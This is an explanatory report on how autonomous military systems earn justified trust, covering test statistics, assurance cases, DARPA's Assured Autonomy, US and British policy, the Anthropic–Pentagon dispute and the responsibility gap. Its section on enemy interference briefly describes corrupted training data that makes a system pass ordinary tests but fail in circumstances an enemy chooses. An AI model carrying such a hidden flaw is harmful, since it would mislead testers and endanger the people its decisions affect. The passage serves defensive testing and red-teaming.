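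Search does not report that the crew trusted the aircraft less after the error. There is little field evidence on how people respond to failed trials, and the nearest comparison is a simulator study by Lyons with 13 fighter pilots. The pilots worked with several drones, and one unreliable drone did not reduce their trust in the others. In PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*, Lyons said other researchers needed to replicate the result. The result conflicts with the British concept note's expectation that trust in a whole system falls quickly when machines become less reliable. Pilots may lose less trust when they can see which machine is at fault.

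Air Force leaders and commentators mostly agree that airmen need more practice with agents. Tucker (2026), in *Will airmen trust AI?*, says they also need new doctrine and permissions. Stassis (2026), in *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*, reports that Kendall, now out of office, said people have to "accumulate a basis for trust over time" through simulations and exercises. The Auto-GCAS study partly supports this, but F-16 pilots gained confidence from real rescues as well as from training. An exercise can substitute convincingly for real rescues only if it allows the machine to fail.

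### From avoiding the ground to choosing targets

Kendall would eventually trust AI with lethal decisions. Once AI does "a better job of deciding who to kill than the person", he said, "let the AI do it" (Stassis (2026), in *‘Let the AI do it’*). Search describes a more limited plan, in which agents may one day handle a whole flight except for selecting targets and using weapons.

The success of Auto-GCAS only weakly supports Kendall's position. Its task, avoiding the ground, is narrow and involves no enemy using disguise or jamming radios. It acts only when waiting any longer would probably kill the pilot, and a false activation usually does no worse than spoil a manoeuvre, whereas a false activation of a weapon may kill someone. Auto-GCAS must also do no harm, a rule that is hard to adapt to a system meant to harm some people and not others.

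A pilot who dislikes an Auto-GCAS recovery can also override it and fly on, whereas a crew cannot undo a missile strike. The Patriot and *Gettysburg* crews had only a minute or two to decide before firing, and targeting software may leave operators even less time.

Defence against drones is a closer match, because the task is fairly narrow and crews can often see whether they have brought a drone down. Michael Hiatt, chief technology officer of the counter-drone company Epirus, argues that crews need to trust their weapons when they have only seconds to respond. He wants people in the loop at first and eventually outside it (Barrett (2026), in *‘It’s not science fiction’*). Hiatt has a commercial interest in this argument, but such a system could build up a record much as Auto-GCAS did, provided that the record also included the friendly and civilian aircraft it had wrongly identified.

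That record is much harder to compile for strikes on people and buildings. An F-16 pilot saved by Auto-GCAS can tell the squadron, and if the system failed, investigators would examine the wreck. After an air strike, the people who know that the target was wrong may be dead or on the other side of the war. Pilots also have a strong reason to learn the limits of Auto-GCAS because overtrusting it risks their own lives, whereas an officer who overtrusts targeting software mainly puts other people at risk.

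## Testing and assurance: the evidence that a system deserves trust

F-16 pilots came to trust Auto-GCAS largely because they saw it save people. An approving authority usually has to decide before a system has that kind of record, so it relies on test and evaluation for evidence of what the system does. Tate calls a system "assured" when the relevant authorities have enough justified confidence in its trustworthiness to authorise its use in specified contexts. The confidence required depends on the risks and benefits, so an authority might accept weaker evidence for a vehicle that carries water than for an armed one.

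### An assurance case for a supply vehicle

Engineers in safety and cybersecurity routinely write assurance cases, and Tate wants the armed forces to use them for every aspect of trustworthiness. Each case has to be about a particular use, because no evidence could show that a machine is trustworthy for everything.

Suppose an army wants an uncrewed vehicle to carry water and ammunition to forward units. The top claim might be that the vehicle is trustworthy enough to make deliveries by day, on tracks the army has surveyed, at up to 30 kilometres an hour and with soldiers on foot nearby. Four sub-claims support this claim and together cover Tate's three conditions: the vehicle does its job, it does no harm, and its users operate it correctly.

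| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| It completes its deliveries | Live runs on many tracks | Wartime tracks resemble the test tracks | Shell craters it cannot cross or avoid |
| It stops for people | Live runs with dummies, simulation, a proof about braking | Its sensors detect anyone in its path | A soldier lying down whom it takes for a log |
| It stops when its sensors are unreliable | Runs with dirty, covered and jammed sensors | Real faults resemble the ones in the trials | A false picture that looks clear |
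| Ordinary crews keep it within its limits | Trials with tired, newly trained soldiers | Units in the field get the same training | A unit short of drivers that sends it out at night |

Even if all four sub-claims are true, the top claim may be false. A vehicle that stops whenever its sensor readings are uncertain is safe for the soldiers beside it, but it might stop on a narrow track under shellfire and block the trucks behind. Nothing in the table rules this out, so the case needs another sub-claim. Writing the argument down makes such gaps easier to find.

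Tate adds that authorities make a series of decisions about a system, and each decision needs its own case. An authority mainly needs to know that the emergency stop works before it lets the vehicle onto a test range, where staff can keep people off the track. It needs evidence for every row before it sends the vehicle to war.

### Operators, commanders and approving authorities

Tate quotes a proposal that testing should "build trust" with commanders and operators by giving them relevant, easily understood data. Tate replies that a commander, like the official who buys the system, needs assurance, while an operator needs to rely on the system at the right moments.

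The approving authority, the commander and the operator need different evidence about the supply vehicle. The authority decides for a whole fleet, and needs failure rates and a list of the conditions in which testers measured them. The commander decides about tomorrow's delivery, and needs to know whether the track and the weather fall within those conditions and what will happen if the water doesn't arrive. The operator may have two seconds to judge whether the vehicle has detected the soldier ahead. Knowing that the failure rate is 1 percent doesn't help with that judgement, but a display that marks each person the vehicle has detected would help.

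Interviews with ten people in British defence and security support this division. *Trust equals less death* (Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard, 2024) quotes a software engineer and regulator with 23 years in the Air Force, who said that many operators do not understand probabilities or graphs and would do better with visual indicators. A helicopter pilot wanted to know how a system communicates failure and whether it declines gradually or all at once, which testers could not establish just by counting failures.

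The engineer also described trust that comes from the chain of command: "I trust something because I'm told to." A soldier who thinks this way does not check the system separately, so any mistake by the approving authority reaches the front line uncorrected. Ten interviews are too few to show how common this attitude is.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose the vehicle fails with probability *p* on each trial, and that the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate, testers look for the value of *p* at which such a clean run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

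(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

If a vehicle completes n independent trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on its failure probability per trial is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 such trials, the bound is 1 percent. The true probability may be much lower, but 300 trials are too few to show that.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure | Time for the clean trials at 20 a day |
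|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 30 | 47 | 2 days |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 15 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 5 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 4 years |

Whether a failure rate of 1 in 100 trips is acceptable depends on the kind of failure. At that rate, fifty vehicles making four trips a day would fail up to twice a day. An army could tolerate two vehicles in a ditch but not two soldiers run over, so the authority needs a separate bound for each kind of failure.

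Testers who demand perfect results will also reject some good vehicles. A vehicle that fails once in 1,000 trips has a 26 percent chance of failing at least once in 300 trials. Testers should therefore decide in advance how many failures they will accept and what counts as a failure. If they decide afterwards, they will be tempted to explain failures away.

### Trials that differ from the war

The arithmetic also requires each trial to provide new information. Suppose the 300 trials were ten runs on each of 30 tracks, and the vehicle always behaves the same way on a given track. The testers then have 30 independent results, and the bound rises from 1 percent to about 10 percent.

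A greater difficulty is that the war may include conditions the trials did not. Suppose that 90 percent of wartime trips resemble the trials and 10 percent do not. After 300 clean trials, the failure rate is probably below 1 percent in the familiar conditions, but it could be anything in the others. The overall rate could therefore be as high as

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100% = 10.9%

With 30,000 clean trials in the same conditions, the figure would still be just over 10 percent. Once testers have a few hundred good results, they will usually learn more from testing on a new kind of ground or in different weather than from repeating the same trials.

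Operational testing tries to reproduce the conditions in which a system will be used. The Pentagon's AI office (CDAO) defines it in *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) as evaluating a system on representative missions, in a realistic environment and against realistic adversaries. Testers still have to guess what the next war will look like.

### What simulation and proof can add

A simulator can run 30,000 deliveries in far less time than a test range, including some that would be too dangerous to stage, such as a child running out from behind a wall. But the 3/*n* rule then gives an upper limit only for the simulated vehicle's failure rate. If the simulator shows dust as an even haze and real dust comes in thick gusts, the result may be badly wrong. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, therefore holds that live data must accompany digital models, to validate and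 update them. Testers might run 100 deliveries both in the simulator and on the range, and use the simulator only for conditions in which the results agree.

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a design meets a specification. Unlike a trial, it can cover an unlimited number of cases at once. For example, engineers might prove that the supply vehicle never drives too fast to stop within the 20 metres its sensors can see. If its speed is *v*, its reaction time *t* and its braking deceleration *a*, its stopping distance is

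*vt* + *v*² ÷ 2*a*

At 30 kilometres an hour, with a reaction time of half a second and a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared, the vehicle needs about 13 metres to stop. On wet clay the deceleration might be only 2 metres per second squared, and the vehicle would need 21.5 metres. It would hit somebody at the edge of its sensor range even though the proof contains no mistake, because the proof assumed stronger braking than wet clay allows.

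Proofs also need a precise specification. Engineers can write one for stopping distance, but nobody has a mathematical definition of what a person looks like to a camera. Large systems are also hard to verify because the number of possible states grows too fast for a computer to search them all. Engineers cannot prove much about the crew either. Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard found that people's behaviour around these systems is too variable for the logic that formal verification requires.

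### DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme

DARPA used electronic brakes to illustrate the problem with learned systems. Engineers can assure the safety of a brake that a driver operates with a pedal, but they could not do so for one that operates by itself using a camera, a trained neural network and controls that adapt as the car drives. According to DARPA's *Assured Autonomy*, existing methods assumed that a system stops learning once it enters service. The programme aimed for "continual assurance", in which engineers give provisional assurance at the design stage, then monitor and update it while the system is in use.

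DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes three demonstrations from the first 18 months:

- **A small aircraft taxiing on an airfield.** It detected an obstacle and went around it. When its camera feed was noisy or obscured, a safety routine stopped the aircraft until it could continue safely.
- **A Polaris MRZR, a light off-road military vehicle.** Researchers used software to find situations in which the AI might behave dangerously, and confirmed them in simulation. The vehicle then had to follow a planned path and avoid obstacles.
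- **An undersea vehicle inspecting equipment on the seabed.** It worked without a map, from basic guidance instead of detailed instructions, and needed much less time and energy than usual.

The work on the Polaris comes closest to solving the wet clay problem. Researchers combined computer-checked proofs about a mathematical model of the AI with a monitor that measured how far the real system departed from the model. A similar monitor on the supply vehicle could detect that the vehicle was braking worse than assumed in the proof and slow it down. Auto-GCAS uses a related approach, often called runtime assurance, in which a simpler safety system takes over from the pilot or software only when necessary.

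DARPA's account gives neither failure rates nor the number of times the teams ran each test. The demonstrations therefore show that the methods can work, but not how often they do. The programme's manager, Sandeep Neema, said the technology still needed important work before real-world use, including better coverage of hazards and changing environments. Stopping was also an easy safe response for an aircraft on the ground, but an aircraft in flight could not do the same. The programme later released a public toolbox and helped start a competition in verifying neural networks, but *Assured Autonomy (Briefing Charts)* still lists challenges for safety-critical use.

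### What is special about learned systems

Testers can read the code of ordinary software to see which inputs it handles the same way, then try a few from each group. They cannot do this with a neural network, because its rules are spread over millions of numbers. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that such "black box" components lead to unknown performance in untested scenarios. One remedy it recommends is cognitive instrumentation, which records what the machine perceives and decides as well as what it does. If a supply vehicle stops in front of a test dummy, the recording can show whether it detected the dummy or reacted to a shadow.

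Learned systems are also prone to fail on inputs unlike their training data. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of AI, therefore requires test data that developers never see, because they could otherwise tune the system to pass. This data must resemble real operations, include examples unlike the training data and allow for faulty inputs.

According to the manual, training is partly random, so repeating it with the same data may produce a different model. Test results therefore apply to one trained model rather than to a design. Engineers may also compress a model to fit a vehicle's small computer, and testers then have to check that the compressed version still behaves like the original.

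Updates after approval raise the same difficulty. Strictly speaking, a new version has had no trials. At the rate in the table, an army that wanted 3,000 clean trials of each monthly update would need five months of testing for each one. Testers can save time by rerunning old cases in simulation and concentrating live trials on whatever has changed, but this assumes that the update has not affected anything else. *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems* (Pomales and Charnetzki, 2025) recommends treating testing as a process that begins early in a system's life, rather than as a single event.

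Language models, which write text in response to a request, complicate testing further because their answers can change with the wording. An analyst who asks whether a ship is carrying weapons parts may get a different answer from one who asks what it is carrying. Testers can put each question in many ways to see how much the wording matters. But if they ask 500 questions in 20 wordings each, a model that lacks a fact will probably get all 20 versions wrong, so the 10,000 answers provide little more evidence than 500 independent trials.

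### Interference by an enemy

The 3/*n* rule treats the situations a machine meets as random, but an enemy will look for the worst one. Suppose the supply vehicle fails in one situation out of 10,000. Testers who run 300 random trials have a 97 percent chance of missing it. An enemy who discovers that situation can recreate it on every track, and the failure rate there will rise from 0.01 percent to nearly 100 percent.

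An enemy can make an autonomous system less trustworthy by deceiving its sensors with decoys, camouflage or jamming, or by corrupting the data it learns from. A system trained on corrupted data may perform well in ordinary tests but badly in circumstances the enemy has chosen.

Other interference damages people's justified trust in a machine. An enemy might make a vehicle fail spectacularly a few times in front of troops, who would then abandon it even though it still works almost everywhere. In *Trustworthy Autonomy and AI in Safety-Critical Domains*, a summary of a 2024 workshop with Australia's defence science agency, Assaad notes that a single accident can eliminate trust almost immediately. Building up too much trust may be more dangerous. If an enemy lets targeting software have a run of easy successes, crews may stop checking its results before the enemy starts to deceive it.

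In adversarial testing, red teams act as the enemy and search for inputs that make the system fail, and developers then fix the weaknesses this reveals. Red teams cannot prove that no weaknesses remain. The Department of Defense manual calls for records of the training data's origin and history to guard against corrupted data. Staged failures need a quick and honest explanation, which is easier if the machine has recorded what it perceived. F-16 pilots kept their trust in Auto-GCAS partly because engineers told them what had gone wrong.

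### Current guidance

For American testers, the 2024 manual covers operational testing and the September 2025 guidebook covers testing during development. The guidebook recommends assurance cases, simulation, runtime assurance, adversarial testing and certifying a system one task at a time. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) adds that developers should test calibrated trust and human-machine teaming early to avoid expensive redesign.

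The September guidebook is advisory and describes measures of human-machine teaming as not yet comprehensive or mature. It excludes decision aids that do not physically act. The 2024 manual excludes generative AI, which includes language models, until test procedures mature. Neither document therefore covers a language model that helps staff choose targets, although American forces had one built into Maven during the war with Iran.

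The British Ministry of Defence's directive on AI, JSP 936 (2024), covers a system's whole life, from planning and data to testing, use and maintenance. British defence engineers have long written safety cases, which are assurance cases limited to safety, so the method should be familiar, though older safety cases mostly concern equipment that behaves predictably.

### Fewer testers

Guidance is of little use without people to apply it. Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983 after M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed its tests. The services test their own weapons, and DOT&E checks whether those tests are adequate. In May 2025 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, ordered deep cuts to the office.

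*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, examined the results of staff cuts at the Pentagon's operational test office. The office had 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026. The number of programmes on its oversight list fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. There were about three programmes per post before the cuts and just under four in January 2026. If the list had stayed at 265, there would have been nearly six.

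Other counts differ, probably because they include different people. Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025) puts the earlier total at 94, while a letter to Hegseth from two Democrats in Congress, published by Senator Warren's office (2026), puts it at 126.

Staff told GAO that they now covered more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both, and that this raised the risk of soldiers receiving weapons with undocumented faults. They also lost access to test data for about two months when the Pentagon halted a support contract with the Institute for Defense Analyses, Tate's employer. CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank* reported that the institute's staff faced possible job losses. The office's staff have an interest in a larger office, and GAO's published findings do not name a faulty weapon that got through because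 of the cuts. Former officials told Defense One that the office's second opinions might get worse without affecting safety.

Rapid programmes may be the largest gap. According to the letter, in February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 "middle tier" programmes, which buy weapons by a faster route. Staff told GAO they were concerned that the services could use this route to avoid tests.

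Outsiders also have less access to test evidence. Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, reports that the office had removed all its public reports from its website. Allies and voters must now rely more on the purchasing government's own claims about whether a weapon works.

The Pentagon's AI office is also short of staff. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, found workforce problems in the office's work on responsible AI. At the time, the Pentagon had 378 reported uses of AI and a new strategy that put speed first. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office had filled three of its ten authorised posts for responsible AI by February.

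### The cost of testing slowly

Hegseth argued that the cuts would speed up deployment as well as save money. His 2025 memorandum on reorganising the test office says redundant work there hinders the Pentagon's ability to "rapidly and effectively deploy the best systems". Delay can lead to deaths. If uncrewed supply vehicles would save one driver's life a month, six more months of testing would lead to six avoidable deaths.

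Testing saves lives only if it finds a fault. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the vehicle has a hidden fault that would kill 30 people before anyone corrected it, and that six months of testing would certainly reveal it. Testing would then save three lives on average, fewer than the six lost to the delay. If the chance were 30 percent, it would save nine. The lives saved and lost would be equal at 20 percent, but nobody knows the chance before the tests. The delay and the fault may also endanger different people, since a driver gains from an early start while a villager beside the track bears some of the danger.

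Testing need not be so slow. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) found that leading companies bring complex products to market quickly by testing them repeatedly during development, and that the Pentagon could do more of the same. The comparison is imperfect because these companies rarely have an enemy trying to defeat their products, but a fault is still usually quicker to fix in a prototype than in a fleet. Jin and Kapusta (2025) propose a framework of claims and evidence for fielding AI quickly without overlooking critical risks. Testers who know which claims matter can skip trials that support none of them.

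An army can also start with a narrower use. If the approving authority first allowed 50 supply vehicles to make four trips a day each on quiet roads far from the front, they would complete 3,000 trips in 15 days, ten times as fast as on the test range. The drivers on those roads would be out of danger at once. The trips would provide good evidence about quiet roads and some about the vehicle's brakes and sensors, but very little about shellfire. They would count as evidence only if somebody recorded every failure and had the authority to stop the vehicles. The Pentagon has been cutting the kind of testers who do this work.

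## Policy and law: who must be satisfied before a system is used

Bad test results keep a weapon out of service only if someone is required to read them and has the authority to reject the weapon. In most countries that authority comes from the defence ministry's own policy, which the ministry can rewrite. International law adds a few obligations.

### The American directive

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), contains some of the most detailed public rules. It requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about when to use force. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explains that the original 2012 version neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a human in the loop. According to Just Security's *The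 Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, American diplomats told the UN in 2016 that the wording was deliberately vague because the right amount of judgement depends on the situation. Some flexibility makes sense, since nobody could approve each shot against a salvo of missiles, but an officer can't use the directive to decide whether 20 seconds is long enough to review a target.

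The directive is more specific about testing and training, which must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must also stay within the time and area its commander intended and, if it cannot, stop or ask the operator. Its controls must be "readily understandable to trained operators". These requirements largely match Tate's three conditions, including the one about users. The directive sets no maximum failure rate and leaves minimum reliability thresholds to the Pentagon's research office.

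The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The research chief must also approve it before development, and the acquisition chief before fielding. The weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, mission, environment, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that it falls outside the original approval. If its software changes every month, somebody has to decide each time whether the change requires a new review.

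Some weapons do not need this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected
- supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or deployed drones by attacking objects such as missiles
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, which could include some jammers

Patriot and Aegis appear to qualify for the exemption for defensive weapons. They still need testing, and crews under missile attack cannot wait for a committee to decide. But Patriot missiles killed three friendly airmen in 2003, so a defensive purpose and a human supervisor do not make a weapon low-risk. The directive also does not apply to cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles or anything that is not a weapon system. Software that only recommends targets therefore seems to fall outside it.

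The line between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons is also hard to draw. Just Security describes a brigade that sends a drone swarm to attack a particular formation of tanks seen 20 minutes earlier. An operator has selected the group, so the swarm counts as semi-autonomous. If the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, it is unclear whether the swarm may search for them one by one. The category can also depend on how people use a weapon. Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly carry out a whole attack with a person only supervising, but in 2023 the company's chief executive said that the operator still made the final decision.

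The 2023 revision of the directive mostly clarified procedure. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the directive grew from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group, but set no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive does not bind the Central Intelligence Agency, which has used armed drones. The organisation also called for transparent reviews and limited use of waivers, which let the Pentagon skip the review.

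In June 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days. That period ended around September, and it is unclear whether a new version has replaced the 2023 text.

### Britain, NATO and the European Union

Britain's directive on AI in defence, JSP 936, covers more than weapons, so it applies to software that helps staff choose targets. It puts into practice five ethical principles that the Ministry of Defence adopted in 2022. One requires relevant people to "appropriately" understand AI systems and their outputs. Each main part of the ministry appoints a senior officer responsible for AI, and project teams must assess ethical risks and refer the more serious ones upwards. Part 1, published in November 2024, sets out what people must do. Publications in this series normally have a second part containing guidance.

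The British approach makes it easier to find out who accepted a risk, while the American directive is clearer about which officials must approve which weapons. Both use the word "appropriate" in places where a tester would want a numerical threshold.

In 2021, NATO's members agreed six principles for using AI: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. The reliability principle closely follows the Pentagon's own, which calls for "explicit, well-defined uses" and testing throughout a system's life. Shared principles give allies a common vocabulary, but NATO does not approve its members' weapons. Two governments can both endorse "reliability" without exchanging the test results that, for example, a Dutch commander needs to see when relying on an American drone.

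The European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes. The European Defence Agency, which helps EU governments cooperate on defence, has tried to fill part of this gap with a 2025 white paper, *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence*. The paper can help governments agree on terms and standards, but it does not oblige any of them to reject a system.

### Legal review of new weapons

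New weapons also need a legal review. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires a state to determine whether using a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances". Britain is a party to the protocol. The United States is not, but it reviews weapons under its own policy. The Pentagon's general counsel coordinates the legal review of autonomous weapons that need senior approval.

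A lawyer can review a conventional shell largely from its design and known effects. With a learned system, the lawyer depends on testers to measure how often the weapon confuses a tank with a bus, and that error rate may differ between a desert and a town. A useful review would therefore state the conditions in which the evidence supports lawful use, much as an assurance case does.

Article 36 covers "means or method of warfare" as well as weapons, which gives lawyers an argument for reviewing targeting software. But few governments publish their reviews, so outsiders can rarely tell whether a review changed a system's design or restricted its use.

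### Faster adoption and new bills in 2026

The Pentagon's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 made speed a priority. Pete Hegseth's memorandum had a section headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism" and ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. In June President Trump told the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*).

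On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the services' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. For *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, Vincent (2026) obtained an internal memo of 30 November that set a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating. The Pentagon was to nominate a commander by 7 January. Creating a new combatant command requires legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth could delegate his existing powers if Congress did not act.

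The command's approved mission is to build affordable unmanned systems rapidly and in large numbers. The published mission statement does not mention testing. But the memo also called for new career fields in robotics. Specialists who spend years with these machines could become something like the handlers Wood recommends, and would be better able than most soldiers to recognise when a machine is unreliable.

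Congress has been working on legal limits at the same time. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill in June, with rules on autonomous weapons based largely on a bill by two senior Democrats. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would:

- turn the "appropriate levels of human judgment" standard and the senior review from policy into law
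- require a way for operators to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control
- require records of the data and logic behind each choice of target
- create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses
- ban the use of AI and autonomy in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon

The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so the draft is not meant to stop it. The draft does not ban AI from selecting targets for nuclear weapons, but a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would. Other senators also introduced bills, including Mark Kelly's *S. 4682* (2026), on human judgement, and Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, on design and safety.

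Writing the standard into law would prevent a future secretary from dropping it with a memorandum. It would not make "appropriate" any clearer, but the required controls and records would give inspectors something definite to check. The draft gives more work to the Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the administration has proposed cutting by two-thirds.

On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text that combined its draft with the bill the House of Representatives had passed in July. The provisions listed above are from the committee's June draft, and negotiators can change or remove such provisions.

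### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The "any lawful use" clause was central to a dispute over who should judge whether an AI model is reliable enough for a weapon. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms allowed military customers to use it for foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

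In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. The company agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the restriction on weapons in emails to the Pentagon. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He said Anthropic based this judgement on its knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and was not trying to second-guess the Pentagon on how to conduct operations.

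Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over the department. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, a Pentagon spokesman said in February that the department did not want autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". Both sides therefore opposed much the same use of Claude at the time, but they disagreed about whether the supplier could prohibit it by contract.

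The Pentagon has a serious argument against letting suppliers set their own limits on military use. Elected governments and their officers answer for the use of force, and they know the mission, the enemy and the alternatives. If every supplier could set its own limits, a commander might discover during a battle that software would not perform a lawful task. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a supplier creates this operational uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses of technology that a mission depends on.

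Anthropic's best argument is that a use can be lawful and still be beyond what the software can do. The company had trained and tested the model, so it knew things about the model's failures that a customer might not. Suppliers usually have an incentive to exaggerate what their products can do, so a supplier's warning is worth hearing. But Anthropic's motives weren't purely technical. It also said that giving up the limits would contradict its values, and a reputation for caution may help it win other customers.

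The limits were also weaker than an ordinary veto. The California court found that they existed only in the contract, and that Anthropic could not enforce them through the software or see directly how the Pentagon was using the model. Anthropic therefore might not have known if the Pentagon had broken the terms.

On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that the company was a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers who might spy on or sabotage the government. Anthropic challenged this in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws:

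| | California, 27 August | Washington, D.C., 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| **Outcome** | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |
| **Main reason** | The government was retaliating against the company for its public criticism | The Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to block authorised uses |

In the California case, the government conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, which management researchers would call a judgement about integrity rather than competence. The court found no clear basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model, and noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating with the company after designating it a risk.

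The Washington judges gave the government more leeway. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that, at a hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box". These are good reasons for keeping a model out of weapons, which was also Anthropic's position, but weaker reasons for singling out Anthropic, since other language models have the same problem. Katsas's majority opinion, quoted by Huamani (2026) in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, rests on the more specific fear that the company might manipulate Claude's design.

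The September ruling allows the Pentagon to keep removing Claude and to bar its use in defence work. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

Both cases concern the Pentagon's power to exclude a supplier, so neither will settle how reliable a language model must be before it controls a weapon. The state should make that decision because it will be accountable for any deaths the weapon causes. To decide well, it needs the supplier's evidence about how the model fails and independent testers to check that evidence. A contract that merely permits any lawful use provides neither. This omission matters more for language models than for most equipment, because the Pentagon's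 2024 manual on testing AI excludes them and Directive 3000.09 applies to them only when they form part of a weapon.

### The commander's position

A commander who orders an attack is answerable for it even if software recommended the target. Under the First Additional Protocol, those who plan or decide on an attack must do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is military, and must call off the attack if it becomes apparent that it is not military. No treaty requires commanders to understand how a neural network works, but they can hardly judge what else needs checking if they know nothing about its error rate.

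The drone's marks were 97 percent accurate in familiar conditions and 60 percent accurate elsewhere, but its commander cannot inspect the software and probably never saw the trials. A commander who ignores a test report listing the conditions in which accuracy fell has taken a known risk with other people's lives. If the report leaves those conditions out, the commander has acted on the best information available and people higher up are at fault. Directive 3000.09 requires technology that "relevant personnel" can audit and explain, but it does not specify whether the commander is one of them.

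"Command responsibility" has a narrower meaning in international criminal law. It makes commanders liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. A machine cannot commit a crime, so the doctrine is hard to apply to a commander whose drone attacks a bus. A prosecutor would usually have to show that the commander personally made a criminal decision, and most war crimes require intent or something close to it. An honest mistake based on bad software would rarely meet that standard, even if it killed many people.

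### The responsibility gap

Philosophers have asked whether anyone at all would be responsible for such deaths. In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow argued that a war can be just only if somebody can be held responsible for the people killed in it, and considered who that might be for a weapon that makes its own choices:

1. The programmers cannot fairly take the blame if they warned that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, or if it learned to behave in ways they could not predict.
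2. The commander cannot fairly take it either, because the weapon chose the target and the commander could neither predict nor control that choice.
3. The machine cannot take it, because nobody can meaningfully punish a machine.

Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical. The most direct reply is that a commander who releases an unpredictable weapon is responsible for releasing it. We blame somebody who fires blindly into a town, even though they cannot predict whom they will hit. This reply works well when the commander knew the weapon was unpredictable, but less well when a year of good results and official approval suggested it was predictable.

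Other replies concern responsibility beyond the individual. A state is responsible under international law for violations by its armed forces, and can owe compensation even if no soldier committed a crime. This may matter more to a bereaved family than a conviction. But states often deny responsibility or delay accepting it, and compensation paid by the state does little to make individual officers more careful.

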